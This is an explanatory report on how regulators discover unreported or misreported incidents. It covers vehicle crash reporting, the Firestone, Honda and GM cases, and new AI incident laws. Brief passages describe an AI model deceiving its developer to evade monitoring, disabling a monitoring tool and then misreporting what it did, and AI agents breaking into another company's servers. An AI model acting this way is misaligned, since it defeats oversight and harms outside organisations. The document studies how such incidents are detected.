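# How Regulators Discover Unreported or Misreported Incidents

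## What companies must report and why regulators depend on them

Incident reporting laws require companies to tell a government agency when one of their products hurts someone or fails in a dangerous way. The agency reads the reports, looks for patterns and decides what to investigate. Nuclear power, aviation and medicine have well-established systems of this kind, as Wei and Heim describe in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Developers of the most powerful AI models came under similar laws only in the mid-2020s. These systems are weak because the agency often hears about an incident from the company with the most to lose by reporting it. If that company stays silent or leaves out the worst part, someone else has to discover what happened.

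A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a regulator about a defined kind of incident within a set time. Its scope depends on who must report, which events count, what starts the reporting period and how long that period lasts. Small differences in wording can determine whether a company that did not report an incident has broken the law.

### The main reporting duties

In the United States, vehicle makers send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, periodic "early warning reports" of death and injury claims, complaints and repairs. Since 2021, a separate Standing General Order has also required reports of individual crashes that involve automation. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers driver assistance that steers and brakes while a human stays attentive ("Level 2") and automated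 driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It binds only the companies on which NHTSA has served it, and there were 106 of these in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

A crash falls under the order's five-day rule if it happened on a public road, the system was engaged at any point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, and the outcome was serious. An outcome is serious if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other exposed road user, or an air bag deployed. For automated driving systems, it is also serious if a vehicle was towed away. Earlier deadlines were shorter. In a December 2021 filing, NHTSA described a one-day deadline for crashes involving a death, a hospital trip or an exposed road user, with an update due after ten days.

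AI companies have no general federal duty to report incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, list the rules that might incidentally cover an AI incident. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they judge it material to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. Neither requirement would apply if a model deceived its own developer.

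Some states have passed their own laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, although only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties. Reports under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It takes effect on January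 1, 2027, the same day as New York's, but many of its duties start only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, as Fischer and Presta explain in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). A separate article of the act, which Wei and Heim cite, provides for reports to national regulators.

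| Duty | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order | Companies that NHTSA has served with the order | Five days after notice of a serious crash; the 15th of the next month for lesser crashes of automated vehicles |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | 72 hours after a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk |
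| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | 72 hours after a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |

The 24-hour warnings go to whichever authority fits the danger, such as the police.

### What starts the clock

Under NHTSA's order, the reporting deadline runs from when a company receives "notice", which means information from any source and in any form, such as a signal from the car, a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. An unverified allegation is enough if the alleged facts would meet the reporting criteria. So a manufacturer can't wait for its telematics (data that a vehicle sends to its manufacturer wirelessly) to confirm a crash that a customer has already described on the phone. In 2026 NHTSA defended this broad definition by saying that it wants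 reports while the evidence is fresh.

Under California's SB 53, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, but the law does not define discovery. Suppose engineers find a suspicious log on March 1 and conclude on March 25 that it shows a reportable incident. The report is due on March 16 if discovery means finding the log, or April 9 if it means reaching that conclusion. The developer has at least an argument for the later date.

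New York's text makes that argument much harder. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Even so, a log that nobody has read probably doesn't trigger the reporting deadline in any of the three states, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has little to report.

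### The California and EU definitions

SB 53 requires a report of any "critical safety incident". The term covers four situations:

- Someone gets into a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) without permission, or alters or steals them, and "death or bodily injury" follows.
- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
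- There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them; or evading the control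 of its developer or user.

Apart from the deception clause, then, everything on California's list needs a victim or a disaster. The deception clause is the only part that reaches a model's conduct inside the laboratory when nobody has come to harm, and it comes with conditions. Someone has to judge whether the deception showed a *materially* increased risk of catastrophe, and the developer judges first. A model that breaks into a stranger's server, copies some files and injures nobody is probably not reportable unless it also deceived its developer in the required way. Fischer and Presta, writing on November 30, 2026, found that no AI "breakout" so far had clearly met the definition, and that New York and Illinois use essentially the same one. (The chapter of SB 53 that protects employees has slightly wider wording, under which property damage from stolen weights is enough.)

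The EU's definition of a "serious incident" also depends on outcomes, but its thresholds are lower. According to Fischer and Presta, it covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. It has no 50-person minimum. It also has no deception clause, so a model caught tampering with its own monitoring would not clearly qualify. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding, which left room to dispute whether the definition applied when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.

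NHTSA wanted its definition of "crash" to be broad and objective so that companies would make few "subjective judgment calls" about what qualifies. A company lawyer has far less room to argue about whether an air bag deployed than about what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means.

### Four ways to break the duty, and one way to stay outside it

An incident is unreported if the company never files a report or files one after the deadline, and misreported if the report contains false statements or leaves out material facts. NHTSA's order covers all four failures in one penalty clause, which applies to any failure to respond "timely, fully, or truthfully", but they present quite different problems for an investigator.

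If a company files no report, the regulator must first learn of the incident from another source. A late report puts the incident on file, but proving it was late means proving when the company had notice, and the evidence for that date may be in the company's own email. With an incomplete report, the regulator knows whom to question and about which day, but still needs a second account of the event to see what is missing. Proving a report false also takes a second account, and may require evidence of what the company believed. SB 53, for example, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

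The rules on corrections also differ. Under NHTSA's order, a company that learns something materially new about a serious crash, such as a worse injury, must update its report by the 15th of the following month. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more "may file an amended report". So an AI developer can file an honest report with few details on day 15, discover on day 20 that the incident was much worse, and have no express duty to amend the report. The ban on misleading statements might apply if the developer kept repeating the old version in public.

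The four failures don't include incidents that the law never required companies to report. Wei and Heim distinguish harm events from near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't, and from hazards, which are dangerous conditions in a system. Reporting laws mostly cover harm events. If a robotaxi swerves and narrowly misses a cyclist, its operator doesn't have to file a crash report with NHTSA. Commenters asked the agency in 2026 to widen its reporting order, but it declined to add near misses because they would increase the burden on industry. Merken and Scarcella conclude that an AI company that finds alarming behavior in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it. Not disclosing it may be a good reason to change the law, but it isn't a violation, and counting it as one would overstate how often companies break the law and how negligent regulators are.

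### Why the regulator starts blind

When something goes wrong, the company has the logs, decides whether the event fits the legal definition, and writes the account that the regulator reads. NHTSA calls the crash reports filed under its order "a primary source of information" on possible defects in automated systems. Some commenters wanted the reports independently verified. NHTSA refused, partly because checking them first would delay them, and said it runs its own investigations where it sees the need.

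The company also has a reason to read the definition narrowly, since its report may become evidence against it. Wei and Heim observe that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine discourages people from coming forward. They are describing voluntary systems, but the temptation to stay silent remains when reporting is mandatory, especially where the company expects that nobody will check.

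How much the regulator can learn without the company depends on the kind of incident. A car crash is hard to hide because it leaves a wreck, often witnesses, perhaps an ambulance record, and a police file. NHTSA refuses to treat most of the information in crash reports as confidential because it is "widely available to the public from law enforcement agencies". The police file may not show whether the software was engaged in the last 30 seconds before the crash, which is the fact that makes the crash reportable under the order. The maker usually holds the data that shows this, but an outsider who knows about the crash knows to ask for it.

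A model might disable a monitoring tool during an internal test and then give its developer a false account of what it did. If no one is hurt and nothing breaks, the only trace may be a few lines among millions in the developer's own logs, and possibly no employee has read them. A regulator can't ask about an event it has no reason to suspect. An incident is easier to discover when the model leaves its test environment and reaches someone else's computers, because a second organization then has logs too. But that organization may detect an intruder without knowing where it came from. Establishing which company's system caused an incident is called attribution, and it can take a lot of work.

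Secrecy makes unreported incidents harder to discover. NHTSA publishes its crash reports every month, with redactions, so a journalist or an injured person can look for a particular crash and notice that it is missing. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the annual public summaries that begin in January 2027 will be anonymized and aggregated. Someone who knows of an AI incident therefore has no public list to check it against.

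Without a second source, regulators also struggle to estimate how many incidents go unreported. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were reported to the US aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff submitted 7% of the reports in the database. Misbehavior inside a developer's own test systems lacks a comparable range of independent observers.

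### How outsiders find out

Outsiders have several routes to an incident that a company did not report, or did not report honestly:

- NHTSA looks through police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported.
- Injured people make claims, and the claims files of insurers and manufacturers then hold events that the regulator's files should hold too.
- In a lawsuit, civil discovery lets each side compel the other to hand over documents and give testimony, including records that no regulator has thought to request.
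- Employees can go to the authorities, and SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who take certain serious concerns to the state attorney general or a federal authority.
- Cameras that the company doesn't own may have filmed the event.
- An organization that an AI system has attacked can investigate its own servers.
- Reporters ask questions, and a company that has to answer them sometimes discloses what it had kept to itself.
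- A regulator that already has a suspicion can send a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers.
- Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must review what developers send but only "may review" what the public sends.

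## Firestone and Honda: insurance claims and missing early warning reports

Insurers often hear about a crash before any regulator does, because owners file claims for the damage. In 1998 an insurance company told NHTSA that one kind of Firestone tire kept coming apart, but the agency did not open an investigation until May 2000. Congress responded to the deaths linked to the tires with a law requiring vehicle makers to report claims themselves. Honda later failed to report 1,729 claims over eleven years.

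### An insurance analyst's email

State Farm insured about one in five American cars. Samuel Boyden, who worked with claims data at its head office, testified under oath about Firestone tires to the U.S. House of Representatives in September 2000. State Farm trained its claims staff to phone head office when they saw something unusual, usually to ask whether there was already a recall. In June 1998, one of them called about a Firestone ATX tire with tread separation, in which the outer layers peel away from the rest of the tire. Three more such calls came in July. Boyden then searched his earlier records and found more cases.

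On July 22, 1998, Boyden spoke to NHTSA and followed up with an email about 21 reports of ATX tire failures. Fourteen involved Ford Explorers from model years 1991 to 1995, and two people had died. Nobody at the agency replied. He received ten more reports by the end of the year. He raised the tires again by phone in mid-1999, and once more on December 2, 1999, when NHTSA called him about several matters and he mentioned that the number of reports was rising. Billy Tauzin, the congressman chairing the hearing, calculated that Boyden had by then told the agency about 66 incidents. In April 2000 NHTSA asked for details, and Boyden sent a breakdown of 70 reports going back to 1996. The agency opened its investigation on May 2, more than 21 months after his email.

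It is less clear whether State Farm also warned Firestone. Insurance Journal (2000) reported that two State Farm spokesmen gave conflicting accounts. One had told the *Los Angeles Times* that State Farm began complaining to the tire maker in 1997. The other said the insurer had only asked Firestone for reimbursement when a tire was at fault. Even on the second account, Firestone was receiving some of the claims from which Boyden identified the pattern.

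### Why the pattern was visible to an insurer

A driver usually sees only one tire failure, which could have been caused by a nail, heat or low pressure, and most people buy a new tire and forget about it. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the House hearing that when the group began its campaign against an earlier Firestone tire in the 1970s, it had received at most 100 tire complaints a year, compared with 15,000 about vehicles. Few of the people who complained gave the tire's identification number or even its model. The existing crash databases weren't detailed enough to make up for this.

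State Farm had records of many crashes in one place, and its staff had noted the tire model in each file. It also had a financial reason to look for a common cause, since it could seek compensation from a manufacturer whose product was to blame.

Ford's experience shows how much depended on having all the claims. Its chief executive, Jacques Nasser, testified that Ford had faced about 50 lawsuits over rollovers and failed tires in ten years and had seen only "a dot here and there". In the summer of 2000, Ford obtained Firestone's own claims data and sorted it by month, factory, tire type and vehicle. According to a case study from Auburn University, 81% of 2,498 complaints about tire failure involved one 15-inch size. Of some 1,699 complaints about tread separation, 84% involved Ford's Explorer, Bronco, Ranger or F-150. Some of that concentration must reflect which vehicles came with Firestone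 tires from the factory. The two companies met on August 5, and four days later Firestone announced a recall of 14.4 million tires, as Rothberg, Bass and Thompson recount in *Firestone Tire Recall* (2001).

So Firestone was the company best placed to see the problem. At a U.S. Senate hearing that year, a senator cited press coverage of a Firestone document that showed a dramatic rise in claims on one of the recalled tires. The document dated from mid-1998, about when Boyden sent his email. According to a House member's summary of Firestone's testimony, the company had looked at claims from an accounting standpoint and had not considered safety.

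### Why 21 reports did not move the regulator

Routine circumstances partly explain why NHTSA didn't follow up on Boyden's reports. He removed names and vehicle numbers from them to protect the privacy of State Farm's customers, so NHTSA would have had to contact him again to reach the owners. He doubted that the agency had ever put his reports in its public complaints database, where another investigator might have found them. State Farm also shared information on about 150 NHTSA investigations and evaluations a year, so the tires were one topic among many.

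Boyden supposed that NHTSA had looked into the 21 reports and decided there weren't enough of them. Ditlow thought this was badly wrong. He said that NHTSA had often opened investigations after two complaints, and that 21 reports was "almost astronomical" because so few people complain about tires at all. He was not neutral, since his organization was suing Ford and Firestone at the time, but a rough estimate supports his view. If State Farm insured a fifth of the country's cars, 21 reports would suggest around 100 nationwide. The true figure was probably higher, because claims staff phoned head office only when they chose to.

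### A television report, and lawyers who stayed quiet

Ditlow said that by late 1999 there were enough lawsuits and rollovers that local media in Texas, California and Florida had begun to investigate. Channel 11 in Houston broadcast a report that one congressman said "connected the dots" before Ford, Firestone or NHTSA had. Tauzin said the station and Boyden were the heroes of the affair, if it had any.

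The known toll rose quickly once people were looking. NHTSA was investigating 21 deaths in early August 2000. By August 15 it was investigating 62 deaths, more than 100 injuries and 779 complaints, and by early September, 88 deaths and about 1,400 complaints. Ditlow knew of at least five deaths since the recall, so most of the increase probably came from older crashes that nobody had connected to the tires or reported to NHTSA.

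Some lawyers had made the connection. "SUV Tire Defects Were Known in '96 But Not Reported", a *New York Times* article from June 2001, said that Ford's engineers checked the federal complaint database in 1999 and found it "virtually empty" because lawyers had not filed complaints about the crashes behind their lawsuits. Strategic Safety, a consulting firm whose work the article discussed, denied that the database was virtually empty and that the lawyers' silence had hampered Ford and the regulators. The Auto Channel published its reply as *Strategic Safety Clarifies the New York Times Article* (2001). In testimony the year before, Nasser said Ford had found nothing useful in NHTSA's data, while Ditlow said the agency had been receiving complaints since the early 1990s and passing summaries to both companies.

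A lawyer with a live case had reason to keep quiet, because if NHTSA investigated and closed its file without finding a defect, the defense could tell the jury. CBS News' *Hush Money?* traced the long silence to secrecy agreements that victims' families and their lawyers had signed when they settled with Firestone. Figures that Ford later gave the House list 21 settlements over a single tire size, beginning in September 1996. The two companies together paid at least $16 million. A lawyer's first duty is to the client, and a family that needs the money may reasonably agree to secrecy to get it. Secrecy agreements can also conceal whatever civil discovery has turned up.

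Other drivers remained in danger because they kept using the same tires. The widow of a Florida minister told CBS that her husband would still be alive if the truth had come out sooner. A lawyer could have sent NHTSA a list with the names removed, as Boyden did, although a strict enough settlement could have prohibited even that.

### What Congress changed

Firestone had no duty to send NHTSA its claims files, so the incidents in them were not reportable in the sense used here. Companies didn't have to report recalls abroad either. Ford had replaced Firestone tires in Saudi Arabia in 1999 without telling the agency, and Nasser pointed out that no law required it to. Ditlow asked Congress to make companies report product liability lawsuits and how often they replaced tires under warranty.

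Late in 2000 Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which gave NHTSA the power to demand early warning reports. Larger vehicle makers must now send the agency quarterly counts of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports. They must also list individually each claim or notice of a death or injury attributed to a possible defect. The first regular reports covered July to September 2003. Manufacturers must report their foreign recalls of similar vehicles too.

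A claim counts under the rules only if it is in writing, and makers don't have to report incidents involving vehicles more than ten years old. Safety Research & Strategies' *Behind the Honda $70 Million Fine* explains that, after a court fight over tire claims, NHTSA kept complaints, warranty claims and field reports confidential but published the death and injury claims. Those claims were the only figures outsiders could compare across companies.

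By October 2011, NHTSA had used early warning reports in 225 investigations, 68 of which it had opened based on that data alone. But its chief counsel told a legal conference that the data was "not early" and sometimes not much of a warning, because investigators had to dig through it.

### How Honda's missing claims came to light

Takata, a parts supplier, made air bags with inflators that could rupture and throw metal fragments at the driver. In May 2009, one of these inflators killed Ashley Parham in a 2001 Honda Accord in an Oklahoma parking lot. Honda received a claim over her death that July. In September, it described the crash to NHTSA in a list of inflator ruptures but left her death out of its early warning report for the quarter.

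Honda gave NHTSA a longer list of ruptures in December 2011. Two employees in the agency's defects office checked it against Honda's early warning reports and found that about half a dozen deaths and injuries were missing from the reports. Honda's *Response to NHTSA's November 3, 2014 Special Order* (2014) dates the two employees' phone calls to early and mid-January 2012. With more careful matching, investigators can also use two lists of the same events to estimate how many incidents are on neither list.

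The Honda manager who took the call said that two of the vehicles were more than ten years old, so those incidents weren't reportable. He promised to look into the others. Honda met with NHTSA on January 26, but the agency then heard nothing more about it for more than two and a half years and apparently never asked again.

In March 2012, Honda's law department changed how staff logged injury claims and pulled just over 100 old files for review, but Honda didn't tell NHTSA what it was finding. A Honda employee had noticed the fault in 2011, before NHTSA did, but nobody had followed up.

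By the fall of 2014, the Takata air bags were a national scandal. On September 19, Honda asked Thomas Klein, a lawyer at the firm Bowman and Brooke, to examine its reporting. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) wrote to NHTSA on October 15, before Honda had told the agency anything. Ditlow, still the Center's director, named two people hurt by Takata air bags whose cases were missing from Honda's reports. One was Parham, and the other was a driver injured in August 2013 whose lawyer had complained directly to NHTSA. Ditlow also compared Honda's totals with those of its competitors.

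| Maker | Death and injury claims reported, 2013 | First quarter of 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 1,716 | 505 |
| Toyota | 1,774 | 377 |
| Honda | 28 | 6 |

Hyundai sold less than half as many vehicles as Honda but reported about three times as many claims over the same 15 months. NHTSA, or anyone else with access to its public data, could have made this comparison years earlier.

Ditlow was right that Honda was underreporting, but the missing claims explain only part of the gap with General Motors. The 1,729 missing claims average about 157 a year over eleven years. Adding that to Honda's 2013 figure gives roughly 185, about a tenth of the General Motors total. Fleet size may explain the rest, or makers may differ widely in what they count as a claim.

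Honda briefed NHTSA on October 17, according to Honda's fact sheet, and disclosed about 400 unreported incidents. NHTSA opened a formal inquiry on October 30. *Honda EWR Reporting* (2014), the opening notice, cites information that Honda had left out Takata incidents and Honda's admission that other deaths and injuries might be missing. On November 3, NHTSA sent 34 requests for information, asking when Honda had first learned of the problem, which claims since 2003 it had not reported and why, and what had happened at the January 2012 meeting. It also asked about three crashes: one that Honda had reported, one that involved a car more than ten years old and for which Honda had received no claim, and Parham's.

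Honda answered under oath on November 24 and gave a new total of 1,729. Eight of these involved ruptured Takata air bags, according to *Honda will pay 70 million in fines for not reporting car deaths* (Nawaguna, 2015). Klein's review indicates that Honda had already told NHTSA about those eight through other channels. NHTSA had not known about most of the rest.

### A blank box and a narrow reading

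*Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting* (Klein, 2014) attributes 431 of the missing incidents to two software faults. Honda's law department kept its claims in a database with a field for the date a written claim arrived, and the program that collected claims for NHTSA skipped any file where that field was empty. Many files began with a phone call, which didn't count as a claim, and when a letter followed, staff often didn't go back and fill in the date. The program also skipped files that staff had labeled with a general heading such as "brakes", because the programmers had linked only the more detailed labels to NHTSA's categories. The people entering the data didn't know that an empty date or a general label would exclude a file, and their 2007 and 2011 manuals didn't mention it.

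The other 1,298 incidents, about three-quarters of the missing total, went unreported because of how Honda read the reporting rule. Makers must report a written "notice" that attributes a death or injury to a possible defect. Honda counted documents sent by claimants or other outsiders, but not those its own investigators had obtained, such as police reports. Klein's team reviewed the files again, counted both kinds of document, and treated doubtful cases as reportable. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement of December 2014, Honda acknowledged that its reading was incorrect.

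Klein found no sign of deliberate concealment. The same data entry errors affected claims about pressure washers and outboard motors, which Honda had no duty to report. The missing vehicle claims were spread across models roughly in line with sales and covered many kinds of fault. This is decent evidence that the software faults were accidents, but much weaker evidence about the narrow reading of "notice", which someone at Honda must have adopted, or about Honda's silence after January 2012. Klein reached no firm conclusion on why nobody went back to NHTSA, but suggested that everyone who knew may have thought someone else was dealing with it. Klein was not an outsider, since his firm was already working for Honda under a general engagement.

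Honda paid $35 million for the missing death and injury reports and another $35 million for leaving out whole categories of warranty claims. Each sum was the most Congress then allowed for a related series of violations, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Honda also had to file the missing reports, write proper procedures and pay for two outside audits.

### What the inspector general found

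In 2014, after General Motors recalled millions of cars over a faulty ignition switch that NHTSA had never identified, the Secretary of Transportation asked for an audit of the agency. The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, audits NHTSA and the department's other agencies. The DOT Office of Inspector General published the results the following June in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015).

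NHTSA checked that early warning reports arrived on time, but not whether they were complete or accurate. It had the legal power to inspect a manufacturer's records for this purpose but had never used it. The head of its defects office told the auditors that the office relied on the "honor system". Staff could also ask a company for the documents behind its figures, but they did so less often over time, which they blamed on their workload. These requests averaged 23 a year from 2006 to 2009 and 4 a year from 2010 to 2014.

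The auditors described the Honda case without naming the company. Officials had told them in May 2014 that one manufacturer reported less than comparable companies and was "conservative" about it. NHTSA had therefore had its suspicions for some time, yet it took no enforcement action until Honda came forward. (The inspector general wrote that Honda disclosed about 1,700 claims that October, but Honda's sworn account has about 400 in October and the full number in November.)

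In November 2004, NHTSA discovered that a large maker of recreational vehicles wasn't submitting required death and injury data. The agency did nothing about it for almost ten years, until a separate problem with a recall led it to open an investigation in September 2014. The company blamed miscommunication and faulty software.

Other companies also failed to report. Safety Research & Strategies, a consulting firm, wrote that Ferrari had not filed a single claim in a decade, and that this emerged through Congress. The firm itself had found that a tire maker and two child seat makers had not reported deaths and injuries.

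Some companies also filed reports that were hard to use. NHTSA sorts faults into 24 broad categories, although an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. Its staff declined to advise companies on which category to choose. Staff told the auditors that some manufacturers avoided the word "fire" and wrote phrases such as "strange odor" instead. When General Motors switched to a newer word-processing format in 2012, NHTSA's screening software couldn't open the files, and nobody noticed until after the ignition switch recall.

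The inspector general made 17 recommendations. One was that NHTSA should check how manufacturers decide which incidents are reportable. Most of Honda's missing claims had gone unreported because of how Honda made that decision. NHTSA agreed to carry out all 17 recommendations. In its reply, it also pointed to the scale of the job, noting that 28 screeners, analysts and investigators had received more than 1.6 million records over the previous decade.

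More staff would presumably have helped, but the shortage doesn't fully explain either case. NHTSA had State Farm's 21 reports in July 1998 and knew by January 2012 that Honda's reports were incomplete. A follow-up call to Boyden or to Honda would have taken very little effort. Both cases support Safety Research & Strategies' conclusion that "Not knowing doesn't seem to be NHTSA's problem so much as not doing".

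In February 2016 the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) reported on how NHTSA had handled recommendations from 2011. NHTSA had written a training plan for its investigators but had not carried it out. Safety Research & Strategies (2016) counted seven critical assessments of NHTSA since 2002, the latest being the inspector general's June 2015 audit.

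## General Motors and OpenAI: evidence that came out in lawsuits

An insurance claim can alert a regulator that a product is hurting people, but it rarely shows why the product failed or what its maker knew, because that evidence is in the maker's engineering files and email. A lawsuit can force the maker to produce those records. A family who sued General Motors (GM) exposed a design change that had baffled the company's own investigators for years. The lawsuits over harm linked to ChatGPT are at an earlier stage, and so far insiders and reporters have revealed more about OpenAI's decisions than the courts have.

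### How civil discovery works

Civil discovery takes place between the filing of a lawsuit and the trial. It usually begins with document requests, in which the plaintiff's lawyers describe the records they want, such as every email about a certain part. The company must produce the records or object. If the two sides can't agree, a judge decides.

Newspapers and authors have sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output and portions of the journal kept by its president, Greg Brockman. Plaintiffs can learn from other lawsuits that a record exists and then ask for it. Brockman's journal had come to light in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to ChatGPT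 Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI lawsuits.

Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before the trial, in a session called a deposition. They can question an individual employee, or require the company to choose and prepare someone to answer on its behalf. In the copyright case, Wang found that OpenAI's chosen witness had not prepared properly, and that repeated objections had hindered the questioning. Lying in a deposition is a crime, but it is hard to prove that a witness who claims not to remember is lying.

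Each side can hire experts to examine the physical evidence. An engineer can take apart a failed component and compare it with others of the same type. In one trial against Tesla, the plaintiffs' side recovered crash data. These examinations matter when the company's paperwork is wrong, because they don't rely on it.

Much of what the plaintiff learns never becomes public. Companies usually ask for a protective order, which forbids the plaintiff from sharing the documents it receives. A document enters the court's file only if someone attaches it to a filing or uses it at trial, and the company can then ask the judge to seal it. Most product liability cases settle before trial, and when they do, sealed evidence stays hidden, according to Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019).

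### The GM switch that kept its old part number

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, and her parents sued GM.

By then, a GM engineer had noticed a pattern of air bag failures and suspected the ignition, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). He also saw that the failures stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether someone had changed the switch.

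Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, had approved a new version in April 2006 with a stronger spring and a longer plunger, which made the key harder to turn by accident. The changes added 90 cents to the cost of each switch and about $400,000 in tooling, according to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014). But DeGiorgio didn't change the part number. GM's records therefore showed the same switch in a 2005 Cobalt and a 2008 Cobalt, and an investigator could reasonably conclude that the switch didn't explain why only the older cars were failing.

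In 2009, a GM safety engineer asked DeGiorgio whether the switch had changed, and he said it hadn't. The Melton family's expert X-rayed switches from early and late model years and found that they were different, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. When the family's lawyer questioned DeGiorgio under oath in 2013, he testified that he knew of no mechanical change, although he had signed the approval for one. He later told GM's investigators that he didn't remember signing it.

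GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out what had gone wrong. His report concluded that "Had others known, the recall would have happened sooner" (quoted in Fortune, 2014). Insurance Journal reported that a handful of engineers in other departments had received emails describing the changed part but apparently didn't grasp what it meant. Another GM engineer, Brian Stouffer, investigated the switches for two and a half years. He got emails from the supplier, Delphi, that pinpointed when the part had changed, but only in the last phase of his investigation. His inquiry ended in late 2013, and GM began its recall in February 2014, about four years after Brooke Melton's death and nearly eight after DeGiorgio approved the new switch.

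The recall wasn't due to the lawsuit alone. Stouffer's inquiry was already under way, and GM's outside lawyers were warning the company by 2011. GM might eventually have found the change by asking Delphi the right question. But its engineers had wondered about a change since at least 2009 without establishing that there was one, and an outsider confirmed it by comparing a few switches. The family's suit probably brought the recall forward, though nobody can know by how much.

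A vehicle maker must tell NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect, and GM later admitted that it had missed this deadline. More evidence surfaced in November 2014, after Valukas had finished his investigation. Insurance Journal (2014) described emails from December 2013, about two months before the recall, in which GM was ordering replacement switches from Delphi. GM did not tell regulators about the order at the time, and the emails did not appear in Valukas's report. Valukas said they didn't change his conclusions, and GM said they were further proof that its system had needed reform. Even an investigator hired by the company could miss relevant records, so a regulator relying on a company's own inquiry should expect gaps.

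### What NHTSA already knew about the switch

NHTSA had a strong lead, though it did not have the X-rays. In October 2006, teenagers died when a Cobalt ran off a road in Wisconsin. A state trooper investigating the crash connected the air bag failure to the ignition switch, according to Business Fleet. NHTSA had commissioned its own investigation of the crash, which identified the same link. The *Staff Report on the GM Ignition Switch Recall* (September 2014), by the majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, concludes that NHTSA had "ample information" to identify a potential defect as early as 2007 but never explored the link. It also criticizes the agency for failing to track similarities between crashes.

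NHTSA's defects office identified the failure of air bags to deploy in GM cars as a potential safety issue but decided not to investigate, according to a 2015 audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. The agency's acting head, David Friedman, defended that decision before Congress in *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014). He argued that the data NHTSA had at the time didn't justify a formal investigation, and that GM had withheld information that would have helped.

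Both accounts can be true. If NHTSA compared the Cobalt's overall crash figures with those of similar cars, it could easily miss a fault that the trooper's report described plainly. The inspector general also told a Senate committee that the office favored issues most likely to result in recalls. That seems a sensible way to use a small staff, but it puts defects with confusing causes at a disadvantage, and the unchanged part number made the cause of this defect very confusing.

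The inspector general linked the switch to more than 110 deaths and 220 injuries. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* reports at least 124 deaths. NHTSA could have commissioned the same comparison of switches that the Melton family's expert made. It also had the legal power to demand documents from GM, but GM's parts records would have misled it about the switch, as they misled GM's engineers.

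### Who can sue, and what stays hidden

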